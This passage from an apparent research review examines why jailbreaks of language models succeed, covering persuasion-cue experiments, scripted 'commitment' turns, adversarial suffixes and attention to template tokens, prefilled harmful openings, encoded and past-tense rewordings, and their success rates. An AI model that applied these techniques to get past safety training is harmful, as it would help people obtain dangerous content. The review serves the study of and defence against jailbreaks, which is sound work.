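| Unity | A sister asks instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | Students are said to look for this often | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | A famous scientist asks instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Technical data imply that time is short | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | The user praises the model's past explanations | 19% | 26% | 7 |
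| Reciprocity | The user has put more effort into a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |

The seven lifts average about 16 points. Excluding the commitment principle lowers the average to about 12, so that one principle has a large effect on it.

The significance tests show that the increases are rarely just chance, but even a small increase can pass them. Each of the 21 comparisons had 3,000 conversations on each side, which is enough to make a difference of about 2.5 points significant.

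The choice of substances also limits how far the 16-point increase generalizes. The researchers picked borderline requests because an experiment cannot detect an increase if the model always refuses or always complies. Borderline requests may be uncommon. When Jordan retried requests from public benchmarks that models had refused once, only 1.9% to 15.0% of them, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals and answers. There is little reason to expect persuasion to increase compliance by 16 points for requests that a model refuses every time.

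### The earlier study of GPT-4o mini

The 2026 experiment followed a simpler one. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated anaesthetic. It tested the same seven principles in 28,000 conversations, 1,000 for each combination of request, principle, and cue (present or absent), and rated each reply only as compliant or not. Compliance rose from 33.3% without the cue to 72.0% with it. In a further 70,000 conversations with other insults and drugs, it rose from about 22% to 51%.

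Meincke and colleagues give two reasons for the smaller lift in 2026. The earlier model was smaller and did not reason before replying, and the insult was an easier request. The second reason does not fit their own data very well. Compliance with the anaesthetic request rose from 38.5% to 76.5%, almost the same increase as for the insult. The researchers had also rewritten their prompts by 2026, so we cannot tell from the two studies how much of the drop came from better models.

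In a pilot that used the original prompts on GPT-4o, a larger model, Meincke and colleagues report that compliance rose from 23% to 33%. This figure leaves out 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle, in which either the control prompt already worked every time or neither version ever worked. None of those showed an increase, so the average increase across all 49 was under 6 percentage points. On GPT-4o mini, the same prompts and requests had produced an increase of about 31 points. Much of the effect reported in 2025 therefore seems to depend on how well those prompts suited GPT-4o mini.

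### Differences among the control prompts

The seven control prompts from 2026 asked the same three models for the same six substances, and none used the principle under test. Their compliance rates still ranged from 19% to 57%, which suggests that the surrounding text affects compliance. This 38-point range is larger than the increase in compliance from any of the seven principles.

In the published example, the control for commitment is just the bare question, so it gives a baseline for the other prompts. It got 47% compliance. Four of the persuasive prompts got less: unity (45%), authority (35%), reciprocity (31%) and liking (26%). If the published examples are typical, asking plainly would have worked better than using any of these four. Each cue raised compliance relative to its own control, but the text around the cue apparently lowered it.

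Incidental wording mattered even more in 2025 tests of GPT-4o mini. The bare request for the anaesthetic succeeded 0.7% of the time. The control prompt for liking, which added a polite lead-in and a friendly remark about people in general, succeeded 99.9% of the time. The researchers had meant this added text as background, but it raised compliance by 99 points. Flattering the model instead gave 99.6%, so the liking principle did not increase compliance further on this request.

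Some controls also push in the opposite direction from the cue. The 2025 control for authority cited someone who knew nothing about AI, and the one for scarcity offered unlimited time. The control for social proof said that only 8% of models had agreed to such a request, which would encourage refusal if it had any effect. In 2026, the controls for unity and authority had a stranger walk up and ask how to make a drug, which might make a reader suspicious. The increase in compliance with the unity cue could therefore come from replacing a suspicious stranger rather than from the request coming from a sister. A third version, in which an ordinary acquaintance asks, would help to separate these effects.

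Running more conversations doesn't solve these problems. Suppose that a researcher tests $m$ wordings of a principle, with $n$ conversations for each version of each wording. The uncertainty in the estimated lift is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) \approx \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much the true lift varies from one wording to another, and $\sigma^2$ measures the randomness of individual replies. A large $n$ shrinks only the second term. The examples that Meincke and colleagues published show one basic wording for each principle, so their figures are precise about those wordings and much less so about the principles. Jordan found a similar pattern across requests, with most of the variation in the effect coming from real differences between requests and little from chance.

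*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, which tests the effect of pressure in medical tasks, has a better design in this respect. It uses three paraphrases for each of six kinds of pressure, including authority, urgency and conformity. It also has a control with no pressure and gives the model the same neutral role as a hospital employee in every run.

Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles, because effect sizes varied substantially with how they worded each one in a prompt. The variation among the controls suggests that even the average increase of 16 points depends on which background texts they chose.

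### Cues that also carry information

In the published example for social proof, both versions described the synthesis as a common topic in university chemistry courses, and the persuasive version added that students often look for ways to do it. This addition may work as social proof, but it is also evidence that the request is ordinary and that the person asking is probably a student. That evidence could reasonably make a reader more willing to answer, even one who isn't inclined to follow the crowd.

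Psychologists make a related distinction between informational influence, where people treat others' behaviour as evidence about what is true, and normative influence, where they go along to fit in. To separate the two, an experiment needs a version that gives the same information without mentioning other people.

Hu and Qu (2026) ran that control on a different task in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They asked six small open models multiple-choice questions, inserted some text, and asked again. In the main conditions, the text asserted the same wrong answer six times, and only its apparent source differed between conditions. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the models then changed to wrong ones.

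| Inserted text | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| An answer option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| The wrong answer, from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer, from named peers | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer, from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity remained when the answer was not attributed to anyone. Attributing it to a panel of experts added about 13 points, while attributing it to ordinary people added nothing. When the models had to answer without seeing the options, the experts' advantage shrank to 2 points. In a separate test on two of the models, describing the same assertions as an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97% to 52%, so the models were not just copying the most recent text. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat a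 repeated assertion as evidence and give it more weight when it looks authoritative.

Changing a factual answer is different from abandoning a refusal, and these models had at most 9 billion parameters. The experiment still shows how much of a "social" effect can be non-social. To test the 2026 prompts in the same way, researchers could describe the synthesis as a routine exercise without mentioning students or anyone else.

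In their interview with Dolan, Meincke and Shapiro said that telling a model that a survey of people had favoured an action made it more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AIs had no effect. This is a good design because only the source of the survey changes, and the result suggests that the source matters, though they gave no figures. But their 2025 prompts also cited the behaviour of other language models, and telling GPT-4o mini that a high percentage of them had complied raised its compliance with the anaesthetic request from 1.0% to 17.5%. It is unclear which result to expect from a human-like model, because people copy others who resemble them, and a model might count as similar to other models or to the people whose writing it learned from.

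The scarcity prompts have a different problem. Both versions presented the request as machine-readable data, and the persuasive version added fields implying that the system would soon restart. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that they hid the time pressure this way because "compliance rates plummet" when newer models detect obvious tactics. Ordinary conversations lack this technical format, and the control prompt that used it got 54% compliance, compared with 47% for the bare question. The countdown to the restart added 9 points to the control's rate. It is unclear whether the countdown worked as scarcity, since a deadline for a computer system doesn't make the information rarer or more valuable.

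The search for a subtler prompt also makes the consistency of the results harder to interpret. Jordan describes the 2026 study as preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to a plan before collecting the data. This prevents them from choosing a flattering analysis afterwards, but they could still pick wordings that had worked in earlier trials. If they dropped the versions that backfired, then 21 increases out of 21 shows that each principle *can* raise compliance when worded well, but not that a typical use of it would.

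### Commitment or precedent?

Commitment raised compliance the most in the 2026 experiments, and in the 2025 experiments it brought compliance to 100% on both requests. In this technique, the user first asks for something related but milder, then makes the real request after the model answers. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique and usually explain it by people's wish to stay consistent.

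The prompt also adds a worked example, which has nothing to do with wanting to be consistent. Before the real request arrives, the conversation already contains a similar question with a full answer. Language models readily continue patterns in their prompts without any change to their parameters (in-context learning), so the model may give a second detailed answer simply because the conversation already contains one. Jordan cites earlier work in which hundreds of examples of compliance made models more likely to answer harmful requests, and examples of refusal made them less likely to.

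Jordan also describes the first answer in the commitment prompts as scripted. The researchers supplied it as part of the conversation, and the model then treated it as its own earlier turn. People can remember whether they really agreed to something, but a model has only the transcript, so a scripted answer is the same input as a real one with the same wording.

The published results allow a rough test of whether chemical detail in the prompt is enough to produce the effect. In the published reciprocity example, the user supplies instructions for the same milder substance that appears in the commitment example. Compliance was only 24% in the control version and 31% in the persuasive one, compared with 83% for commitment. So it seems to matter that the model appears to have given the earlier answer itself. The prompts differ in other ways, but the comparison counts against the idea that any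 relevant example is enough. It fits both consistency and a form of in-context learning in which the model continues the pattern of its own turns.

Not every earlier answer has this effect, either. Jordan had nine models answer a harmless factual question before making a sensitive request on the same subject. This lowered compliance on all nine, by about 18 points on average. On GPT-5 mini, compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5%, whereas Meincke and colleagues' commitment prompts raised it from 32.7% to 65.8% on the same model. The figures are not directly comparable, because Jordan's requests were for critical opinions about institutions. But they suggest that the earlier answer has to resemble the one the user wants next, as in-context learning predicts. Commitment could also explain this, because answering a neutral question does not commit the model to answering a sensitive one.

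In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) provide evidence that self-attribution matters. They gave eight models moral dilemmas and recorded each model's preferred answer. They then planted a different answer and attributed it to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. GPT-4o switched to the planted answer 91% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. The prompts contained no worked example, so the difference must come from the attribution.

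The effect was much weaker in newer models, where the gap between the model's "own" answer and another AI's was 5 to 27 points. Wang and Koch also tested the wording separately on four models and found that the word "your" accounted for most of the effect, but removing it made almost no difference on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Attribution alone may not explain the size of the 2026 commitment effect, since that effect appeared in fairly recent models.

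In a similar experiment, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replaced the model's earlier verdict on a moral question with planted text, then had a user dispute it. Adding the model's own reasoning to the bare verdict reduced the effect of the dispute by only 3.1 percentage points on average across nine models. In this setting, most of the earlier turn's influence did not depend on its length. A worked answer to a technical question could have a different effect, because it demonstrates how to complete a task and a moral verdict doesn't.

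Three further versions of the commitment prompt would separate the explanations more directly.

| Earlier part of the conversation | Prediction if consistency is the cause | Prediction if in-context learning is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Another assistant gives the milder answer in a quoted exchange | Little increase | Much of the increase remains |
| The model agrees to help with such questions but answers none | Much of the increase remains | Little increase |
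| The model answers several milder questions instead of one | Depends on whether each answer strengthens the commitment | Compliance keeps rising with the number of examples |

The second version is the most informative because it contains a commitment but no example to copy. None of these experiments would rule out a combination. Training on human conversations could teach a model that speakers usually act in line with what they have said, and the model could apply that lesson through in-context learning. This explanation would still need evidence that the model responds to the commitment itself, because a model that copied the format of any previous answer would give the same results in the existing study.

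### How far the parahuman claim goes

Meincke and colleagues conclude that language models share a general, human-like susceptibility to social influence, which they attribute to patterns learned from human writing and feedback. Their best argument is that the effect appeared in models from three companies with different approaches to safety training, so a quirk of one company's training is an unlikely explanation. But models from all three companies also continue patterns in their prompts and use context to judge what a user probably wants. If these more general abilities caused the effect, it would also appear in all three companies' models.

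Meincke and colleagues also note that their 2025 effects were about ten times as large as is typical in social science experiments. A model that merely reproduced human tendencies should not be so much easier to influence than people are. The difference may come from the testing conditions, since each experiment used borderline requests and carefully chosen wording.

Meincke and Shapiro also see a human parallel in how newer models resist tactics they detect, since people often resist once they notice that someone is trying to manipulate them. But a drop in compliance alone doesn't show that a model has detected a tactic. The door-in-the-face technique lowered compliance on three of Jordan's nine models by 15 to 23 points, and none of the 5,400 replies in that condition mentioned a persuasion tactic. One of the three was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been susceptible to Cialdini's principles.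 Its susceptibility evidently varies by technique, and "parahuman" is too broad a term to predict which techniques will work.

The unity and authority prompts come closest to isolating a social cue. In the published examples, both put the model into a short fictional scene as a chemistry student, and the wording barely changes between versions. Compliance was 23% to 25% when a stranger asked, 35% when the famous scientist asked and 45% when the student's sister asked. For one steroid, Knowledge at Wharton reports that compliance on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 6% when the stranger asked to 66% when the sister asked. Prompt length and politeness cannot explain these differences, so the result supports the weak form of the social explanation, in which cues that influence people also influence models.

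It gives less support to the strong form. The scientist is long dead and the sister belongs to an invented character, so neither is a real person with a claim on the model's help. The model may just be writing what a student in the story would say. The cue also changes what a reader would infer about the request, since a scientist probably has a scholarly purpose and a sister is less alarming than a stranger. Testing a famous person with no connection to science would help separate the effect of fame from that of purpose, and testing a sister with an obviously bad motive would show whether kinship still matters when it offers no reassurance.

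The two versions in the authority pair also differ in where they name the scientist. Both mention the scientist when they set the scene, but the persuasive version repeats the name immediately before the request. The model might respond to who is asking or to a famous name in that position. An experimenter could test this by keeping the name next to the request while the stranger does the asking.

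## Experiments on position and attention

Adversarial suffixes are the clearest candidates for jailbreaks that work without persuasion, because they contain no argument that a person could follow. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced the standard way to find them. A program searches for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, without scoring the string for meaning. When such a string defeats refusal, researchers can study how the model works internally without first separating out the effect of persuasion.

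### From the suffix to the chat template

Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2, a small Google model, optimising each on a single harmful request. They then tested the suffixes on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Blocking attention from the suffix to the chat template tokens made successful jailbreaks fail, but blocking it to other later tokens, such as the opening words of the reply, did so only occasionally. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether the suffix works only by getting the model to open with a word like "Sure", from which the rest of the answer follows. They wrote an agreeable opening for the model and again blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens. For most suffixes, this still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks, so the suffix must do more than supply the opening.

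They also ran the experiment in the other direction. They took 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had a suffix that failed. During the failed run, they replaced what attention delivered to the template tokens with what it had delivered in the successful run. The model complied in most cases, even though the prompt still contained the failed suffix. Extending the replacement a few tokens into the reply raised compliance slightly further. The effect of a suffix therefore passes mostly through the few template tokens just before the reply.

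To measure how strongly a suffix takes over this position, they used a dominance score. Let $c$ be everything that attention adds to the hidden state of the last template token in a given layer, and let $c_S$ be the part that comes from a group of tokens $S$. The score is

$$D_S = \frac{\langle c_S, c \rangle}{\lVert c \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so a suffix's score can rise only if the scores of other text fall. In one example, the harmful request's share began to shrink after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in layer 20. The trend remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts that the model had refused, so a high score is not just a by-product of success.

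Finally, they weakened this flow of information while the model was running. They ranked the connections from the user's text to the template tokens by attention score and shrank the top 1% to a tenth of their size. They could do this without knowing which part of a prompt, if any, was a suffix.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Loss on a knowledge test | Loss on a helpfulness test |
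|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% | 9.3% | 1.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 60.0% | 16.3% | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0% | 23.7% | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |

The small losses suggest that ordinary prompts depend much less on these few strong connections than suffixes do.

*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) found that moving the same optimised tokens to a different place in the prompt changes how often they succeed. Persuasion doesn't easily explain this. A reason for answering a request is normally about as good before the request as after it, so if the string's content convinced the model, moving the string should make little difference. The finding is evidence against Zeng and colleagues' suggestion that even unreadable strings may somehow persuade the model.

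We can infer little from this about readable appeals. The search tunes each string to a particular place next to a particular request, and moving the string undoes some of that tuning. Nobody tunes a readable appeal, such as a sentence about a famous scientist, this way. Readable appeals might be just as sensitive to position, but researchers would have to show that separately.

### The first words of the reply

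The template tokens matter so much because the model computes the start of its reply there, and that start often determines whether it refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a problem it calls shallow safety alignment.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that the chat version of Llama 2 opened 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same requests. Starting its replies with a refusal phrase reduced this rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, because the base model had learned from ordinary text how a refusal usually continues. A developer can therefore make a model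 look safe by changing little more than its opening words.

The arithmetic of probabilities shows why such a shortcut satisfies the training objective. The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token of the reply and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. If training pushes the first factor to zero, the whole product is zero, even if the model would be certain to continue the harmful reply once it had begun.

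To check whether real models take this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models at each token position in a set of harmful answers. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as they differ. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later for both Llama 2 and Gemma. They also wrote the start of a harmful answer for the model and let it continue. Given the first five tokens, Llama 2 continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

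They then trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. The table gives attack success on the same benchmark before and after this training.

| Attack on Llama 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
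| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The suffixes kept about half their success, which fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that suffixes do more than supply an agreeable opening. The last row may also explain why sending Llama 2 the same request many times, as Nguyen and colleagues did, can eventually work. If refusal depends on a few opening tokens, each attempt is another chance for the model to open differently.

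Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why safety training tends to affect mainly the opening of a reply. When a model is trained on a sample refusal, the training signal on each token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Tokens that are already very likely therefore change the model very little. A base model gives the first words of a refusal a low probability, but the later words mostly follow from the first. Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that $p$ comes close to 1 later in the reply. When they measured $p$ on two Llama base models, it rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off around 0.5, so the training signal should shrink later in the reply without vanishing. They also found that a model can switch to a harmful answer even after a long stretch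 of refusal, so training it to refuse for longer does not fully solve the problem.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, located more precisely the part of the reply that determines whether a small Qwen model refuses. Kwon forced the reply to open agreeably, which cut refusals to 7% or less, then added a signal associated with harmful requests back into the model's hidden states. The test window covered the forced opening and the next 18 tokens. Adding the signal to the first half of the window brought refusals back up to 42%, about the same as adding it to the whole window (41%). Refusals reached only 6% when the signal was added to the second half at double strength, and 9% when it was added to the first token alone. In this model, then, the decision depended on several early tokens together.

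Kwon also tested whether the forced opening works by attacking something specific to safety training, and it apparently does not. In a base model without safety training, blocking the early reply's attention to the forced opening cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The opening seems to work because language models continue what they have started, including harmless text such as a recipe.

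Newer training methods can extend the effect of safety training further into the reply. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which presents training examples in stages, suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of the reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, on average across three models. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation before it commits to an answer, and the effect of safety training is spread over that assessment and peaks near the decision. The 2026 persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues used models that reason before they reply, so the first tokens those models produced were not part of the reply. Measurements on Llama 2 cannot show where in their output such models commit to refusing.

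Shallow alignment is compatible with both explanations of jailbreaks. An appeal that changes the first few words from refusing to agreeing may get a full answer, whether by giving the model a reason or by drawing its attention away from the request. Shallow alignment might also help explain why small social cues affect models more than people, since a slight influence on the first words can change the whole reply. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that finding parts of a model that control refusal does not show that its safety as a whole is just a filter added on top.

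### Tokens and attention heads behind individual jailbreaks

Averages over many attacks can hide differences between them. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces LOCA, a method that explains one jailbreak at a time. LOCA starts from a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, supplies a large set of directions in hidden-state space, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept. LOCA looks for the single token and direction where copying a value from the refused run into the jailbreak run should do most to restore the first word of the refusal. It makes that change, recalculates, and repeats the search.

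On Llama 3.1, LOCA restored refusal with about six changes on average, whereas two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. In layer 3, LOCA's changes fell mostly on the user's own text, in layer 7 there was no strong pattern, and in layer 15 they shifted towards the chat template. In the middle layers, the changes also fell almost exclusively on punctuation. This is partly because Kumar and Ahuja counted every template token as punctuation, but punctuation inside the user's text also carried some of the effect. This suggests that the model gathers information from the words of the prompt in its early layers and stores some of it at punctuation marks and template tokens for later use.

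Kumar and Ahuja studied one readable jailbreak, which told Llama that it was running in a special developer mode. Two changes in layer 11 were enough to restore refusal. At a template token, they strengthened a concept that is usually active on harmful requests, and at a punctuation mark, they weakened one that is usually active on harmless programming questions. They conclude that the jailbreak made the request seem less harmful and more like a coding question.

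If that is right, something like the model's assessment of the request had changed, as the strong form of the persuasion explanation predicts. But the prompt gave no good reason to see the request as harmless, and may only have resembled the technical text in which harmless questions usually appear. The labels are also uncertain. When Kumar and Ahuja repeated the analysis in layer 3, the last change that LOCA needed *strengthened* a concept associated with harmless questions, and they could not explain why this led to refusal.

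LOCA has two further limits. It measures refusal mainly by the first word of the reply, so it can miss cases where the model opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. It also finds changes that are enough to restore refusal, but the jailbreak may have removed refusal through different changes.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied attention heads instead of tokens. They collected requests that Llama 2 and Llama 3 refused in plain form but answered after a jailbreak. Of about 10,000 attempts, only 378 on Llama 2 and 176 on Llama 3 met this condition. They measured how much each head contributed to the refusal direction, a direction in hidden-state space along which refused and answered requests differ. In Llama 3, 21 heads, mostly in the first few layers, responded to harmful requests but contributed less to refusal under attack. Another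 17, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more under attack.

Yin and colleagues sorted the heads by how they changed under attack, so one group was expected to go down and the other up. Their intervention is more informative. On plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused, they pushed the output of some early heads away from refusal. With eight heads, compliance rose to 95.0% on Llama 3 and 81.6% on Llama 2. Intervening on about 20 random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%. A few early heads can therefore control whether the model refuses, though Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may also work in other ways.

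They then traced each head's change to particular parts of the prompt. The words of the harmful request affected both groups of heads about equally. The difference between the groups came from the text the attacker added, which typically lowered the early heads' contribution by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the middle heads' by about the same amount. The model thus kept a signal associated with refusal in its middle layers while it complied. Removing the middle heads' contribution weakened that signal by only 14% on Llama 3 and 18% on Llama 2, so other components must help sustain it.

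Yin and colleagues analysed all the attacks together, including unreadable suffixes, readable prompts refined by a model, and long lists of examples, so this result does not show whether the added text worked through its meaning. Separate results for each kind of attack would show whether a readable prompt suppresses the same early heads as an unreadable suffix.

### What a change in attention can show

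In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) compared different kinds of attack. They measured how much attention the model gives to the harmful request just before it replies, as a fraction of the attention it gives to the same request when sent alone. During a suffix attack on Gemma 2, the median fraction fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. It also fell under readable jailbreak prompts and prompts with many examples of compliance.

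Any added text would cause some of this fall, because a head's attention weights over the preceding tokens add up to 1, so the new tokens take a share from the request. The unoptimized suffix had already lowered the fraction to 0.8. The fraction then fell to 0.3 during the search while the suffix stayed the same length, so the choice of tokens must have caused the further drop.

For the readable prompts, Hu and colleagues replaced a growing share of the surrounding text with the letter "x". The attacks became less successful, and attention returned to the request. Replacing the text keeps the number of positions roughly fixed but destroys its meaning, grammar and format together. The result would be the same if the original text had worked by giving the model a reason to comply.

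Jailbreaks don't require a fall in attention to the request either. When Eddoubi and colleagues put the optimised tokens before the request, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request, but the attacks still succeeded. The early layers gave more attention to the added tokens, and information from those tokens could have influenced everything that followed. Attention weights show how strongly a head attends to each token in one layer, but not how much those tokens affect the reply. Experiments that block or transplant a connection are better evidence of that effect.

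Even those experiments cannot rule out persuasion by themselves, because all context affects the model's answer through attention, including context that should change it. Suppose a cautious model misreads a question about how to kill a child process and refuses to answer. The user adds that the process is running on a Linux server, and the model explains the command. Blocking attention from the added sentence to the template tokens would probably bring the refusal back, and transplanting the same information into the original conversation would probably remove the refusal. These results would match what Ben-Tov and colleagues found for suffixes, even though here the model has correctly understood a relevant fact.

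The argument that suffixes don't work by persuasion therefore depends on other evidence. The strings have no readable content, they dominate the template position unusually strongly, and moving them changes how well they work.

The handwritten jailbreak that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested lacked this unusual dominance, and other readable jailbreaks may lack it too. If they can succeed without it, the explanation for suffixes may not apply to them.

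### Moving readable text

A direct test would move a readable appeal to another place in the prompt without changing its wording. No published study appears to have done this for jailbreaks. The closest experiments change the prompt's content as well as its order.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, divided four role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions. They tested all eight combinations of these parts without changing the wording or order of the parts they kept. A part that did little alone could have a large effect when other parts were present, so studies that test a persuasive cue against only one background may misjudge its effect. Reversing some of the changes that role-play caused at the template tokens restored refusal, so readable prompts work at least partly through the same position as suffixes. Every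 prompt has to influence the reply through that position, however, so this result does not show that readable prompts and suffixes work in the same way.

Jordan kept the final request identical and changed what came before it. When a model had just refused an unrelated request, compliance rose by 16.8 points on Claude Opus 5 but fell by 30.5 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. Jordan added a new exchange rather than moving an existing one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of content.

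Some evidence from outside jailbreaking suggests that models are sensitive to the order of persuasive text. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), models asked to choose the more persuasive of two messages strongly favoured whichever came second. However, judging a message is a different task from acting on it, and a preference between two messages may not apply to a single appeal.

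Even if moving a readable appeal weakened it, the appeal could still have worked by persuasion, because order matters to people too. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) describes a 1946 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people read a list of words describing someone and formed impressions that depended more on the words they read first. *Examining the Ordering of Rhetorical Strategies in Persuasive Requests* (2020) treats the order of a writer's strategies as part of what makes a request persuasive.

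Language models also have a structural reason to be sensitive to order, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. An appeal placed before the request can change how the model represents every word of the request, but one placed after it can affect only the tokens that follow. A person who finds a reassuring remark at the end of a letter can reread the beginning with it in mind, while the model can combine the request and the appeal only at later positions. The same appeal might therefore have less effect after the request, even if the model responds to its meaning.

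A good experiment would need four versions of each prompt, with either the appeal or a neutral sentence of the same length placed before or after the request. If $C$ is the compliance rate, the effect of position on the appeal itself is

$$(C_{\text{appeal, before}} - C_{\text{neutral, before}}) - (C_{\text{appeal, after}} - C_{\text{neutral, after}})$$

The neutral sentences control for the effect of adding any text in those places. If the appeal raised compliance by a similar amount in both, its success could not depend on one favourable position, and its content would be the more likely cause. A large difference would be harder to interpret, since it could come from a mechanical weakness or from the ordinary ways order changes how a message comes across.

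## Gaps and habits left by training

Experiments on position and attention show where a jailbreak takes effect, but they don't explain why safety training failed to prevent it. Most explanations of that failure start from two ideas that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, neither of which refers to persuasion.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

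Competing objectives arise when a prompt puts a model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to be safe. Suppose a user asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together and insists on a one-word answer. The model's instruction training favours "Yes", but its safety training favours a longer reply with a warning. If the model answers "Yes", it may have registered the risk and followed the instruction anyway.

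Wei and colleagues argue that this conflict is part of the training objective. Their example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, whose training maximised roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(\text{ordinary text})]$$

The first term rewards replies that people prefer, including refusals. The second penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, and the third rewards it for predicting ordinary text. Refusing can therefore lower the model's total score if a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation of the text so far. Adding more data or parameters would not remove this trade-off.

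Mismatched generalisation occurs when safety training fails to cover inputs that the model is otherwise able to handle. For example, a developer might train a model, using only English examples, to mention allergens whenever it gives a recipe. If a user then asks for a recipe in Welsh, the model may write a good one, because it learned Welsh in pretraining, but fail to mention the allergens.

To test for competing objectives, Wei and colleagues tried pairs of instructions on 32 harmful requests. The instructions in each pair differed mainly in whether they made refusal awkward. Telling GPT-4 to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase worked on 22% of the requests, and telling it to open with a plain greeting worked on 6%. Forbidding the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25%, and encouraging that wording worked on none. The samples are small, but the comparison is good because both versions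 gave the model an extra instruction to follow.

Evidence for mismatched generalisation came from requests written in a standard computer encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of them, while the smaller GPT-3.5 answered 3%, mostly because it could not read them. A more capable model can thus be easier to jailbreak if its ability to understand unusual inputs outpaces its safety training.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of these commercial models, so they describe their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two ideas a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tried to test mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that the combination falls further outside the model's safety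 training. But competing objectives could also explain a combination's success, because each added technique may increase the pressure to comply.

Many jailbreaks are hard to assign to one idea or the other. Both of these papers class a claimed educational purpose under competing objectives, since it appeals to the model's training to be helpful. But the claim also makes a request look less like those in safety training, which would be mismatched generalisation, and gives the model a reason to answer, which would be persuasion.

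A model's writing occasionally shows the conflict between its objectives. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reproduces two replies to requests that combined dangerous content with a silly formatting rule. In both cases the model's reasoning mentioned the formatting and the danger, and the model wrote a refusal in the required format, but in one it then supplied the dangerous content.

### The past tense

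In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a change of tense, which makes no social appeal to the model. They had GPT-3.5 reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with 20 attempts at each request, then repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives the share of requests that GPT-4 graded as successful.

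| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
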